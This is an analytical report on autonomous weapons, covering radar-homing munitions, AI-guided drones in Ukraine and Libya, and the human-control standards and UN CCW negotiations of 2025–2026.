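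IAI advertises that a crew can launch Harpy "without prior intelligence on the target's location", so its users may not know whether there is any radar in the area.

IAI's brochure *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025) describes Harpy as "fully autonomous", a blunter description than most makers give their weapons. It also claims "unmatched mission success in combat", without giving figures, and "over 40 years" of operational experience, although the Center for the Study of the Drone dates Harpy's unveiling to the early 1990s. IAI may be counting from the start of development in the 1980s. Bode and Watts note that nobody outside the armed forces knows whether they have ever fielded Harpy in an autonomous mode.

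A radar's signal reveals its type but not who owns it or what is near it. Russia and Ukraine both use air defences of Soviet design, so a library entry for one of those radars would match sets on either side of the front. The signal also stays the same if the crew parks the radar beside a block of flats. But very few harmless objects transmit like an air-defence radar. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge that a child walking down the street will not have a powerful radar in a backpack, whereas a system that recognises images might mistake the child for a soldier.

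IAI's *MINI HARPY Anti-Radiation & Electro-Optic Loitering Munition* (2025) describes a smaller successor to Harpy with both a radar-homing seeker and a camera, so it can attack a radar that has stopped transmitting. IAI advertises "automatic search and engagement" of fixed and moving targets "of all types". However, Shephard Media's *IAI launches Mini Harpy loitering munition* (2019) reported that operators keep control until the last moment and can stop an attack at any stage. Mini Harpy can thus attack many more kinds of object than Harpy, but its operator can intervene, which Harpy's "fire and forget" design does not appear to allow.

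### Drones that follow a marked object

Most of the drones that journalists in Ukraine describe as "AI-powered" do less than Harpy. Pilots steer small attack drones by live video, which they tend to lose just before impact. Russian troops place portable jammers with a range of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. Hills and buildings also block the signal as the drone descends.

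Terminal guidance steers a drone through the last stretch of its flight. The pilot finds a truck on the screen and flips a switch. Software draws a box around the truck, tracks it as it moves, and steers the drone into it, even if the radio link fails. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a camera and computer module that does this for 50 to 100 dollars.

The drone controls the attack without the pilot for only a short time. At 100 km an hour, it crosses a jammer's radius of 200 to 300 metres in 7 to 11 seconds. A vehicle driving at 30 km an hour moves 60 to 90 metres in that time, but the pilot has seen it a few seconds earlier, so the drone doesn't have to identify it.

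A drone can also track an object without recognising it. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes the Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone of foam and plywood, as following whatever moving, high-contrast object its operator has locked on to. The software does not classify the object, so it would follow an ambulance just as it would a tank if the operator locked on to one. Ordinarily the operator alone selects the target, though lawyers can argue about whether the drone does so when two similar vehicles cross in front of it.

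In a strike near the Russian-held village of Borysivka, the crew chose the target and software guided the drone to it. *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*, a January 2026 report from the Vietnamese outlet VTC News, describes the attack. Reconnaissance had spotted signs of a Russian drone team moving into abandoned warehouses. Two Ukrainian pilots attacked with ordinary drones and lost both to jamming. A third crew then flew a Bumblebee, a small drone with terminal guidance. The navigator confirmed the building by comparing the camera picture with a digital map, and the pilot switched control to the software. The Bumblebee lost its link near the ground but still hit the outer wall, while another drone filmed it. Nobody knows whether the strike hurt any soldiers. The software was following the building, so the Bumblebee would have hit the same wall even if the team had already left.

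### How many, and how often they hit

Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions in 2024, about half a per cent of the nearly two million it contracted that year. In March 2025, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that the armed forces wanted at least half of their 2025 purchases to have AI guidance, Breaking Defense reported. No published count shows how close Ukraine came. The military news site Trench Art dates large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 for short-range drones and to 2026 for fixed-wing drones that fly farther behind the front. According to VTC News, drones piloted by people for the whole flight were still the majority at the start of 2026 and caused most of the casualties. The makers of the Bumblebee say it had flown more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025. Russian specialists have examined a captured Bumblebee and described its electronics, which confirms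 what the drone is but not how often it has flown or hit a target.

CSIS cites reports that Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 of the more expensive Lancet. CSIS also says that every mass-produced Molniya has basic homing. If so, weapons with simple tracking are far more common in this war than any that search for their own targets. But the launch figures do not show how often the homing took over.

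The best-known claim about effectiveness, which CSIS took from its interviews, is that autonomous guidance raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so that one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine. Some improvement is believable, since a drone that keeps steering after its link fails must hit more often than one that crashes, but the size of the gain is harder to accept. CSIS summarises it as three to four times, while its own ranges allow anything from three and a half to eight. It also reports that highly skilled pilots already succeed 30–50 per cent of the time, so their success rate would only roughly double. Some interviewees sell these systems, and nobody has published a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the software.

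Other evidence is mixed. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, citing Reuters, quotes a pilot who credits the guidance for a hit on what appeared to be a tank 20 km away. Makers advertise success against vehicles moving at up to 80 km an hour, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reports that such drones cannot reliably hit moving targets. The maker of the Lancet claimed hits on fast Ukrainian naval drones, which suggested that the munition was homing by itself. Ukrainian specialists who studied video of the strikes told CSIS that the Lancet's path looked more like a human pilot's.

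### Drones that choose what to attack

A drone that searches for its own targets needs software that recognises them, such as a trained neural network. CSIS describes ZIR, a Ukrainian module that distinguishes infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks, and can lock on from a kilometre away. Such software aids a human decision when a pilot picks a target from the objects it marks, but it selects the target itself if it steers the drone into one of them without the pilot's choice. Switching between the two may only require changing a setting.

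Both armies deploy decoys such as inflatable tanks, and Ukrainian developers often retrain their networks to keep up. After each retraining, they have to test again what the network will accept as a target.

The Russian V2U is the clearest case of a drone that selects its own targets. Ukrainian specialists who took apart examples from June and July 2025 found modems for the mobile phone network. According to CSIS, those from October and November had no modem or other means of communication, so nobody could have guided them or called them back. They carried a commercial computer module and a neural network trained to recognise vehicles, infrastructure and human activity. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon and has continued to do so despite civilian casualties.

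The missing modem is strong evidence that the drone flew without a link to an operator. Ukraine, which supplied the finding, is a party to the war, but the absence of a part leaves little room for interpretation. It does not establish how the drone picks its targets, because a cruise missile flying to a fixed point needs no modem either. For that, CSIS relies on the software and on observed behaviour, above all an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. This happened before the modems disappeared, so an operator with a working link could have redirected the group. The incident is therefore weaker evidence that the drones select their own targets than the wreckage from the autumn.

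A 2026 CSIS paper on definitions states that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", with the V2U the closest, but later states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The first phrase seems to require a machine that also plans its own mission. A weapon that cannot do that can still select and attack a vehicle without anyone's approval.

Accounts differ on how far Ukraine's Hornet drone chooses its own targets. In May 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) cited Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, as saying that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto military targets "as they find them". The developers had trained the software on thousands of hours of war footage. But Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове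 вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, a Bulgarian summary of reporting by Business Insider, quotes an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment who describes a Hornet with a satellite link to its operator. Steep dives sometimes break the link, and target lock then completes the attack. On this account, people still mostly choose the targets.

Both men could be right, since crews could use the same drone either way. Neither account gives the number of strikes, if any, that nobody approved. Officials have been just as general about longer-range drones. According to the Ukrainian ministry, these drones navigate by comparing the ground with satellite images, then identify military equipment on live video and steer themselves for the final approach (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system*, 2026). The ministry does not make clear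 whether a person has chosen the target before the final approach.

The same ambiguity surrounds Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airbases with drones hidden in trucks. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft. It also said that some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads detonated automatically on detecting a target. No independent source has confirmed that any particular aircraft was hit this way. People had at least chosen the place with unusual care, and little at an airbase could be mistaken for a parked bomber.

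Ukrainian specialists mostly expect operators to remain. One expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* in September 2026 described drones that search for and identify targets on their own once an operator has brought them to the right area. He warned that a drone flying 200 km alone could suffer an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. A developer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* said both sides could already go further but did not do so widely.

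There is much less documentation from other wars. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters in November 2026, mentions concern about weapons with autonomous functions in Sudan and the Middle East and says their degree of autonomy varies, but describes no particular attack.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Long before the V2U, many newspapers reported that a drone had hunted people by itself for the first time. Their source was a report to the Security Council by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021). The Panel described how, in 2020, forces of Libya's UN-recognised government pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops with armed drones "or" with lethal autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish quadcopter with a warhead. The Panel wrote that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

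The Panel established that the Kargu-2 had reached Libya and counted its transfer among Turkey's breaches of the arms embargo. It also asserted how the weapons were programmed, but it did not identify any strike that a Kargu-2 made without an operator, or anyone killed in one. The Panel's sentence lists several kinds of weapon joined by "or" and describes targets as "remotely engaged", which if anything suggests that somebody was at the controls. Rockets and heavy artillery were also firing at the same troops. Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" autonomous use. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, replied that the drone could work autonomously but that "we don't necessarily know if it was".

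The manufacturer, STM, advertised learned recognition of vehicles and people, but this doesn't show that the capability was used. Wreckage could not have shown it either because, as Kallenborn pointed out, a Kargu-2 looks the same whether a person or its software is choosing the targets. The V2U's missing modem is more informative because it rules out a person choosing the targets.

The Panel's list of weapons transferred to the same side also includes a Harpy, identified on 6 April 2020, seven weeks before the Kargu-2 entry. Hardly any of the headlines were about the Harpy, although its maker calls it fully autonomous and it had been on the market for decades.

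### Groups that share out targets

If six drones attack six trucks and each picks one at random, they hit about four different trucks on average, because some drones pick the same one. They can reach all six if the trucks are divided among them. People can assign each drone its own truck before launch, or the drones can report their choices to each other by radio, or watch one another and infer which trucks are still free.

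Drones that divide targets among themselves need not have much discretion. If a commander has picked a convoy, his decision covers its trucks, whichever drone attacks which. What a drone does when it has nothing left to attack matters more. It may return, destroy itself harmlessly, or look for a target outside the convoy, which would go beyond what the commander decided.

Drones that run the same recognition network do not provide independent checks on a target. If the network mistakes a certain bus for a troop carrier, seven drones approaching from the same side will probably all make the mistake, and all seven could attack the bus.

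Claims about drones working in groups go well beyond the evidence. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* repeats STM's claim that 20 Kargu drones can work together. The Russian company Kronshtadt promoted a combat aircraft that would direct ten smaller drones, but CSIS found no sign that anyone had fielded it, and the company was close to bankruptcy by August 2025. In Ukraine, CSIS found only small experiments. V2U drones fly in groups of six or seven, scatter when air defences destroy one of them, and then regroup. CSIS infers from photographs that painted marks on their wings may let them recognise each other by camera. There is little public evidence of drones dividing targets among themselves, which is harder than flying as a group.

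### Old and new on seven measures

The age of these weapons is a poor guide to how much they leave to the machine. The table compares them on seven measures that affect whom they might hit by mistake. The column for searching drones is based mainly on what CSIS reports about the V2U.

| Measure | Phalanx on automatic | Anti-ship missile with radar seeker | Harpy | Drone with a marked target | Drone that searches by camera |
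|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Fast objects approaching the ship | Large ships | Transmitting radars | Whatever the operator marks | Vehicles, equipment, perhaps people |
| Surroundings | Sea around the ship | Sea, sometimes with other traffic | Mostly land | Battlefield and roads | Battlefield, roads and towns |
| Area | A few kilometres | Up to thousands of square km | A wide area, set before launch | The last 1 to 3 km | A range of 40 to 60 km |
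| Duration | Hours on watch, seconds per attack | Minutes | Up to nine hours | Less than two minutes | One flight |
| Number of attacks | About five bursts before reloading | One | One | One | One each, several for a group |
| How recognition was built | Limits on speed and course | Strength and position of echoes | Library of radar signals | Person recognises, software tracks | Network trained on images |
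| Ability to recall | Override, if there is time | None without a radio link | None advertised | Until the link fails | None without a modem |

Harpy is an older weapon, but it operates with less human control than some newer drones. In 2021 the ICRC told the CCW that armed forces mostly used autonomous weapons against certain military objects, for limited periods, in restricted areas without civilians and under close supervision. Phalanx fits that description well. Harpy attacks only one kind of object, but it can spend a working day over land with nobody supervising it. With a new drone that has target lock, the operator picks the individual target seconds before impact.

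The drones that search by camera combine features found separately in older weapons. Like Harpy, they look for targets nobody has located, and nobody can call the V2U back. But Harpy's long search is tolerable, to the extent that it is, because almost nothing civilian resembles the air-defence radars it attacks. The camera drones look for trucks and people, which are harder to tell apart from civilian ones.

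### The same seeker on a road and at sea

The share of vehicles flagged as targets that are actually military depends heavily on how many civilian vehicles are nearby. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system detects 90 per cent of the military vehicles it sees and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the civilian ones. On a road with 10 military and 1,000 civilian vehicles, it would flag 9 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones, so only about 47 per cent of the flagged vehicles would be military. A drone that dived at the first vehicle it flagged would be slightly more likely to hit a civilian vehicle than a military one.

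A missile with the same error rates might search a patch of sea with one warship and two merchant ships. On average, it would accept the warship 0.9 times and a merchant ship 0.02 times per search. About 98 per cent of the ships it accepted would be warships, although the software is no better than before.

On the road, finding 99 per cent of the military vehicles would raise the share of correct flags only to 50 per cent. To match the result at sea, the system would have to cut false alarms from one civilian vehicle in a hundred to one in 5,000. Close to the trenches, where there are few civilians, the original system might do well enough. With ten military and ten civilian vehicles, 99 per cent of its flags would be correct. A test there would be a poor guide to how the same drone would perform on the supply routes to Crimea, where Ukraine has used its Hornets. The rate of false alarms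 would probably be higher on such a road too, because army trucks look much more like civilian trucks than tanks do.

False alarms accumulate the longer the system watches. If another thousand civilian vehicles use the road in the next hour while the ten military ones stay parked, the system flags ten more civilian vehicles and no new targets. A Harpy circling over the same road does not make these errors, because none of the traffic transmits like an air-defence radar.

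A person checking the drone's flags could correct many of these errors. If they recognised all nine military vehicles among the 19 flagged and rejected nine of the ten others, the share of correct flags would rise from 47 to 90 per cent. The drone would have to send its pictures back and wait for an answer. A Hornet can do this while its satellite link holds, but a V2U without a modem cannot.

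## Human control as a legal and diplomatic standard

If an operator approves every target within a second of the drone flagging it, a human is in the loop, but the drone hits the same vehicles it would have hit without one. Cases like this led many states and lawyers to pay less attention to whether a person is in the loop and more to the quality of that person's control. International humanitarian law supports this change because it places duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and they need to know enough to fulfil those duties.

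Diplomats and campaigners use three main phrases for the role people should keep in the use of autonomous weapons: "meaningful human control", "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The wording is similar, but each phrase would require something different of the same ship's crew.

### Three standards for one crew

The British organisation Article 36, named after a treaty article on the legal review of new weapons, introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. It started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts him, without understanding the situation, does not control the weapon in any real sense. In 2016 Article 36 listed what control requires. The technology must be predictable, reliable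 and transparent. Users need accurate information about the result they want, how the weapon works and where they will use it. They must be able to judge and intervene in time, and somebody must be accountable.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven made the idea more precise by setting two conditions. Under *tracking*, a system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Under *tracing*, at least one of those people must understand what the system can do and accept moral responsibility for it. Neither condition requires a person to act at the moment of attack.

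Phalanx satisfies the tracking condition fairly well on an empty ocean, because almost anything that meets its criteria there is a missile the crew wants to stop. When a friendly jet tows a target past the ship, the crew has a good reason to hold fire, but the gun cannot respond to that reason. The same gun can therefore meet the condition in one situation and fail it in another, unless the crew compensates by keeping it in manual mode. The theory explains such cases better than it settles them, because it does not specify how closely a weapon must follow its users' reasons.

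The American standard calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" rather than human control. A captain who studies the shipping in an area and then fires a missile that nobody can recall has exercised judgment, although he no longer controls the missile. The American standard is therefore the easiest of the three to apply to weapons already in service. It is also the hardest to fail, because the Pentagon does not define "appropriate".

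Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, the CCW's expert group, people need context-appropriate judgement and control to ensure that a weapon's use and effects comply with international law. Because the purpose of control is to keep an attack lawful, a crew needs more of it in a crowded strait than in open ocean. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports that delegates still disagreed about the phrase in September 2025. After the group adopted its final text a year later, the American delegate spoke of "control and human judgment", and Italy's described people as exercising it "directly or indirectly", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Indirect control could include a captain only setting limits before launch.

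The table shows how the standards apply to a frigate armed with a Phalanx and a missile that its captain could send against any destroyer of an enemy class. No court or conference has ruled on either case.

| Standard | Phalanx switched to automatic | Missile sent against any destroyer of a class |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | The crew understands what the gun will fire at, knows which friendly aircraft are near and can stop it; an officer answers for the choice of mode | Hard to meet, because the crew does not know which ship the missile will attack and cannot intervene without a radio link |
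| Appropriate levels of human judgment | A trained commander judges that the threat justifies automatic mode | The commander judges the area and time, after senior officials have approved the weapon |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | The crew uses automatic mode only while it can anticipate what the gun may hit, and can switch it off | The crew limits the area, time and targets enough to anticipate the effects; the missile can deactivate or destroy itself |

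The standards differ little for the gun but greatly for the missile. The American standard leaves most of the decision to officials, while the result under the CCW standard depends on how much other traffic is in the area. Article 36's standard would probably rule out the launch unless the crew had a working link and somebody to watch the sea at the other end.

### What the December draft required

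The December draft turned its general phrase into measures that states "should" take. Weapons would operate under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assessed the legal obligations and took ethical considerations into account. Users would limit the types of target and the duration, area and number of engagements. A weapon would need human intervention to change its own mission parameters significantly, for instance by learning during the mission. People would be able to deactivate it in time, or it would destroy or neutralise itself. It would also stay within a defined perimeter and attack only military objects.

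The limits on area and duration reinforce each other. If civilian traffic is evenly spread and keeps changing, a drone that searches four times the area for four times as long examines about sixteen times as many civilian vehicles, any of which it could mistake for a target. A limit on the number of engagements caps how many such mistakes can become attacks. Phalanx's short range limits the area it covers, and its small magazine limits how many targets it can engage. The draft set no figures, so a state could have chosen a very large area and a very long time and still claimed to have limited both.

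The rule on self-modification protected the decision people had already made. A gun that corrects its aim during a burst is still the weapon its crew switched on. But if the gun lowered the minimum speed it requires of a target, it could start firing at objects the crew never expected it to attack. Engineers and lawyers would still have had to agree on which changes were significant.

The deactivation rule joined its alternatives with "and/or", so a fire-and-forget missile that blew itself up after finding no target could comply even if nobody could recall it. This makes the rule practical for existing missiles, but it does not protect a ferry that the missile finds before running out of fuel.

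### What the negotiators took out

Some of this disappeared before the final week. In August, the ICRC criticised the removal of the restriction to military targets in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). On 3 September the chair dropped a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters, under which, in the December version, states were to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript, he dropped it because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Switzerland called the revised draft the minimum basis for moving forward and warned against further cuts.

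More cuts followed on the last day. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese agency Xinhua, relays a Washington Post account based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. According to that account, American and Russian diplomats used a closed meeting to remove the requirements that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, that users consider ethics, and that a human review AI-identified military targets before a strike. Each of the two countries had brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»* adds, citing Human Rights Watch, that the text also lost its references to the design and development of weapons and to explainability and traceability. It now refers to IHL instead of international law generally.

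Statements on the record support much of this account, but not its claim about who was responsible. A week later, according to the United Nations transcript, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name the delegations. Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of guidance on applying human judgement and control in practice. France said the missing elements included limits on a system changing its own mission parameters. Türkiye had still referred to a paragraph about mission parameters on the last afternoon, so negotiators probably removed or weakened that limit in the final hours.

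| Measure | December 2025 draft | Adopted text, as participants describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement and control | Needed for compliance with international law | Kept, and tied to IHL |
| Limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements | Included | Not among the deletions participants named |
| Timely deactivation or self-destruction | Included | Not among the deletions participants named |
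| No significant self-modification | Included | Missing, according to France |
| Attacks on military objects only | Included | Removed by July 2026 |
| Regard for ethical considerations | Included | Deleted |
| Legal review of modified weapons | Included | Missing, according to France |
| Ban on making or transferring weapons unusable under IHL | Included | Deleted on 3 September |
| Predictable and reliable functions | Absent; in the draft by June 2026 | Deleted on the last day |

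Panama's complaint may also cover some of the limits in the second row, so their absence from the lists of deletions does not prove that they were kept unchanged.

The United States already follows some of the rules its diplomats reportedly removed. Tan notes that several provisions of the 2023 Pentagon directive resemble the deleted passages. The two positions can be consistent, because a government can revise its own directive whenever it likes, and President Trump had ordered a revision in June. An international text is much harder to change and could become the basis of a treaty. The chair acknowledged on 3 September that some delegations considered certain terms neither agreed in IHL nor understood the same way by everyone. That objection is fair for "explainable" but weaker for "reliable", because engineers have long known how to test reliability.

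### When nobody knows the exact target

Suppose a captain sends a loitering munition to search a strait for six hours and attack any destroyer of one enemy class. He does not know which destroyer it will find, if any. He is still bound by the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions, but he has to apply them to a range of possible attacks.

For *distinction*, he can check before launch that only the enemy has destroyers of this class and that nothing harmless in the strait closely resembles them. He also needs to know how often the munition makes mistakes. If it mistakes one merchant ship in 200 for a destroyer, and 40 merchant ships pass during the six hours, the chance of at least one mistake is about 18 per cent. Limiting the search to one hour, when about seven ships pass, cuts the chance to about 3 per cent. The law does not set a permitted error rate, but a captain who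 could have searched for one hour would find it hard to defend searching for six.

*Proportionality* is harder, because the expected harm depends on where and when the munition strikes. Suppose a ferry will be close to the destroyer for 20 minutes of the six hours, and an attack during that time would kill 100 passengers. If the munition is equally likely to attack at any minute, the expected loss is between five and six civilians, which a captain might consider acceptable for a destroyer. But any actual attack would kill either 100 passengers or none. Somebody watching the strait would wait until the ferry had passed.

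Whether a commander may judge proportionality by the average across strikes depends partly on what counts as one attack. If he sends ten munitions and regards them as a single attack, the military advantage of nine strikes on isolated warships could outweigh the civilian harm from a tenth beside a ferry. If each engagement is a separate attack, the tenth must be proportionate by itself. The ICRC rules out this averaging by demanding that every possible strike be lawful. A low limit on the number of engagements would make the disagreement matter less.

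*Precautions* include a duty to cancel an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. If the munition has no radio link, the captain will not learn of either. He cannot recall an artillery shell, but a shell is in the air for perhaps a minute. Much more can change during a six-hour search, so he needs a better reason to use a munition without a link.

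Not knowing the exact target does not by itself make an attack unlawful. A Phalanx crew, for example, does not know which missile the gun will shoot down. Limits like those in the December draft narrow the range of possible attacks that people have to assess in advance.

### Does responsibility fall into a gap?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be blamed for a war crime committed by a truly autonomous weapon. The programmer could not have foreseen it, the commander did not control it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Since a just war requires someone to be answerable for deaths, he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

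The argument does not apply to states in the same way, because a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether a person or a machine chose the target. A state may still refuse to accept that responsibility. The United States compensated the families of the passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 without admitting legal liability, even though people had decided to fire.

For individuals, the gap partly predates autonomous weapons. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though some courts have accepted recklessness. A soldier who shoots a civilian after an honest and reasonable mistake has usually committed no crime, and the same would be true of a captain whose missile makes a rare error. Investigators still found human errors in the Yugiri and Tornado shootdowns, even though the weapons were automated. In the Tornado case, several organisations shared responsibility.

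Responsibility is harder to assign when a drone uses a trained neural network to recognize targets. Suppose an army tests one near the trenches, where it performs well, and then sends it to a busy supply road, where it hits a bus. The commander relied on an approved weapon, the official who approved it relied on the tests, and the engineers delivered what the contract required. Nobody can explain why the network classified the bus as a target, but somebody decided to use the drone in conditions unlike those of the test. Each person can plausibly blame another unless the rules require a particular official to sign for that decision, so that investigators know whom to question.

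Much of the responsibility gap therefore exists because people lack certain duties before a weapon is used, and governments can create those duties. The gap remains when everyone did their job and the weapon still made a rare mistake. Sparrow would distinguish this case from a faulty shell, because a shell doesn't choose anything. The distinction matters less for current weapons, which "choose" by matching sensor data to a type of target that people selected.

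*Statement on Box V* (2026), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, holds that responsibility and accountability "can only be possible if there is meaningful human control". This is largely right for individuals, since a court can hardly convict a captain for something he could neither foresee nor prevent, but it is too strong for states. The statement also supports measures that help users understand how a weapon functions. The December draft had several, including understandable displays and training, and required states to have ways of investigating incidents. On 3 September the chair reduced a paragraph on accountability to its "essence" to avoid interfering in states' internal matters, and France later listed the practical implementation of accountability among the missing elements. The loss of traceability may matter most, because investigators need a record of what the weapon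 detected and why it attacked.

### The cases for and against new rules

The ICRC wants a treaty with two bans, one on unpredictable autonomous weapons and one on those that target people. Its proposed wording for the second ban covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and weapons with a target profile that represents people. States could use other autonomous weapons within limits.

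The ICRC's best argument against using autonomous weapons to attack people is that a person's legal status can change in seconds while his appearance stays almost the same. A soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender is no longer a lawful target, but still wears the same uniform and may be holding a rifle. The ICRC therefore finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It also fears that police forces or criminals would acquire such weapons.

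For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC would permit attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. This would exclude a civilian bus, which may be a lawful target while it carries troops but not after it returns to its ordinary route. The rule would allow Phalanx to shoot down missiles and Harpy to attack military radars. A person, but not a missile, could select a ship like Atlantic Conveyor, which was a lawful target in 1982 only because of how Britain was using it.

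A warship may have several hundred people aboard, and its crew can surrender too, which weakens the case for treating warships differently from soldiers. The ICRC can answer that a warship remains a recognisable military object for far longer than a soldier remains an active fighter. This is a good reason to treat the two differently, but it only reduces the risk of attacking a crew that has surrendered.

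Campaigners share most of these aims and add that governments will find these weapons much harder to give up once armed forces have bought them and built their tactics around them. Before the November conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The loss of agreed safeguards on one day in September also suggests that a text without legal force offers little protection. The most serious objection is that the states most likely to use such weapons may refuse to join a strong treaty. The treaty could still influence manufacturers and allies, but it would not bind the armies of states that stayed out.

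Russia says it has seen no convincing argument for additional restrictions, and that states should decide for themselves which forms of human control to use. A stronger argument for this position, which does not require trusting Russia, is that existing law is enough. It is already illegal to send a drone that cannot distinguish buses from troop carriers to a busy road, so a treaty that repeats the ban would add nothing. New rules could even do harm if they pushed navies towards simpler seekers that cannot recognise a ferry. India similarly warned in September against stigmatising new technology.

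But an engineer or a captain cannot learn from general rules how long a weapon may search, or who must retest it after an update. Austria fears that each state will answer such questions differently, which could undermine the law they all claim to follow. The American delegation accepted part of this point when it asked for more work to clarify present obligations, including how the existing rules apply and when states should review modified weapons.

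Türkiye stated its view for the record hours before the group adopted the report. According to the United Nations transcript, it understands the references to control and human judgment as creating no new legal standards beyond IHL. It said they should not "be read as requiring constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. In its view, autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, would remain permissible within limits that a person has authorised.

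Türkiye is right on the narrow point, because no navy could meet a standard of constant direct control with a fire-and-forget missile, or with a Phalanx that has four seconds to fire. But few participants demand such control, and even Article 36's standard requires only timely judgement and the possibility of timely intervention. Türkiye rejected the most extreme reading without specifying how much control a crew does need. Its defence industry, which makes the Kargu-2, also has an interest in a permissive reading. The statement is one state's understanding of a non-binding text. It does not establish what the other 127 parties meant, although they can expect Türkiye to resist a broader reading later.

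### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the September text. Support for negotiations had grown in the preceding months. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, 66 of them parties to the convention. In October, 163 states backed a call in the UN General Assembly's First Committee to negotiate an instrument, according to an ICRC statement quoted by Anews. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch negotiations on rules.

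They did not get a negotiating mandate. Early on Saturday 21 November, the conference agreed by consensus to spend two more years on the subject and to "elaborate" a possible instrument by 2028, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. The group of experts can recommend whether the result should be legally binding, Anews reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

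The previous mandate was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The group now has to produce the instrument itself, which is a step forward, though a smaller one than most states wanted. The conference's Swiss president told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Delegates will argue over wording whichever verb the mandate uses, but a government that never agreed to negotiate can more easily maintain that it has no obligation to agree to a treaty.

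Accounts of who prevented a stronger outcome differ mainly on how much the United States was to blame. Activists quoted by the Associated Press accused both Russia and the United States. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* cites a Guardian report that Russia led the opposition and had delayed proceedings from the first day. Diplomats told the Guardian that the American delegates sought consensus, although Washington was reluctant to accept a binding treaty. South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, Britain, France and Germany also preferred a non-binding agreement, while more than 100 states wanted new law.

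The same report lists European and NATO states, along with China and Iran, as supporting or ready to support a new protocol. That fits poorly with the position it attributes to Britain, France and Germany. France had told delegates in September that the next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, but did not say the instrument had to be binding, so both descriptions may be partly right.

Several of these governments had opposed binding rules before. The Japan Times' *Japan and U.S. block advancement in U.N. talks on autonomous weapons* (2021) reported that Japan, the United States, Australia, South Korea, India, Russia and Israel opposed treaty negotiations at the previous review conference. China was already open to binding measures, provided states first agreed on definitions. The September text supplies a working characterisation, which removes one reason to delay binding measures.

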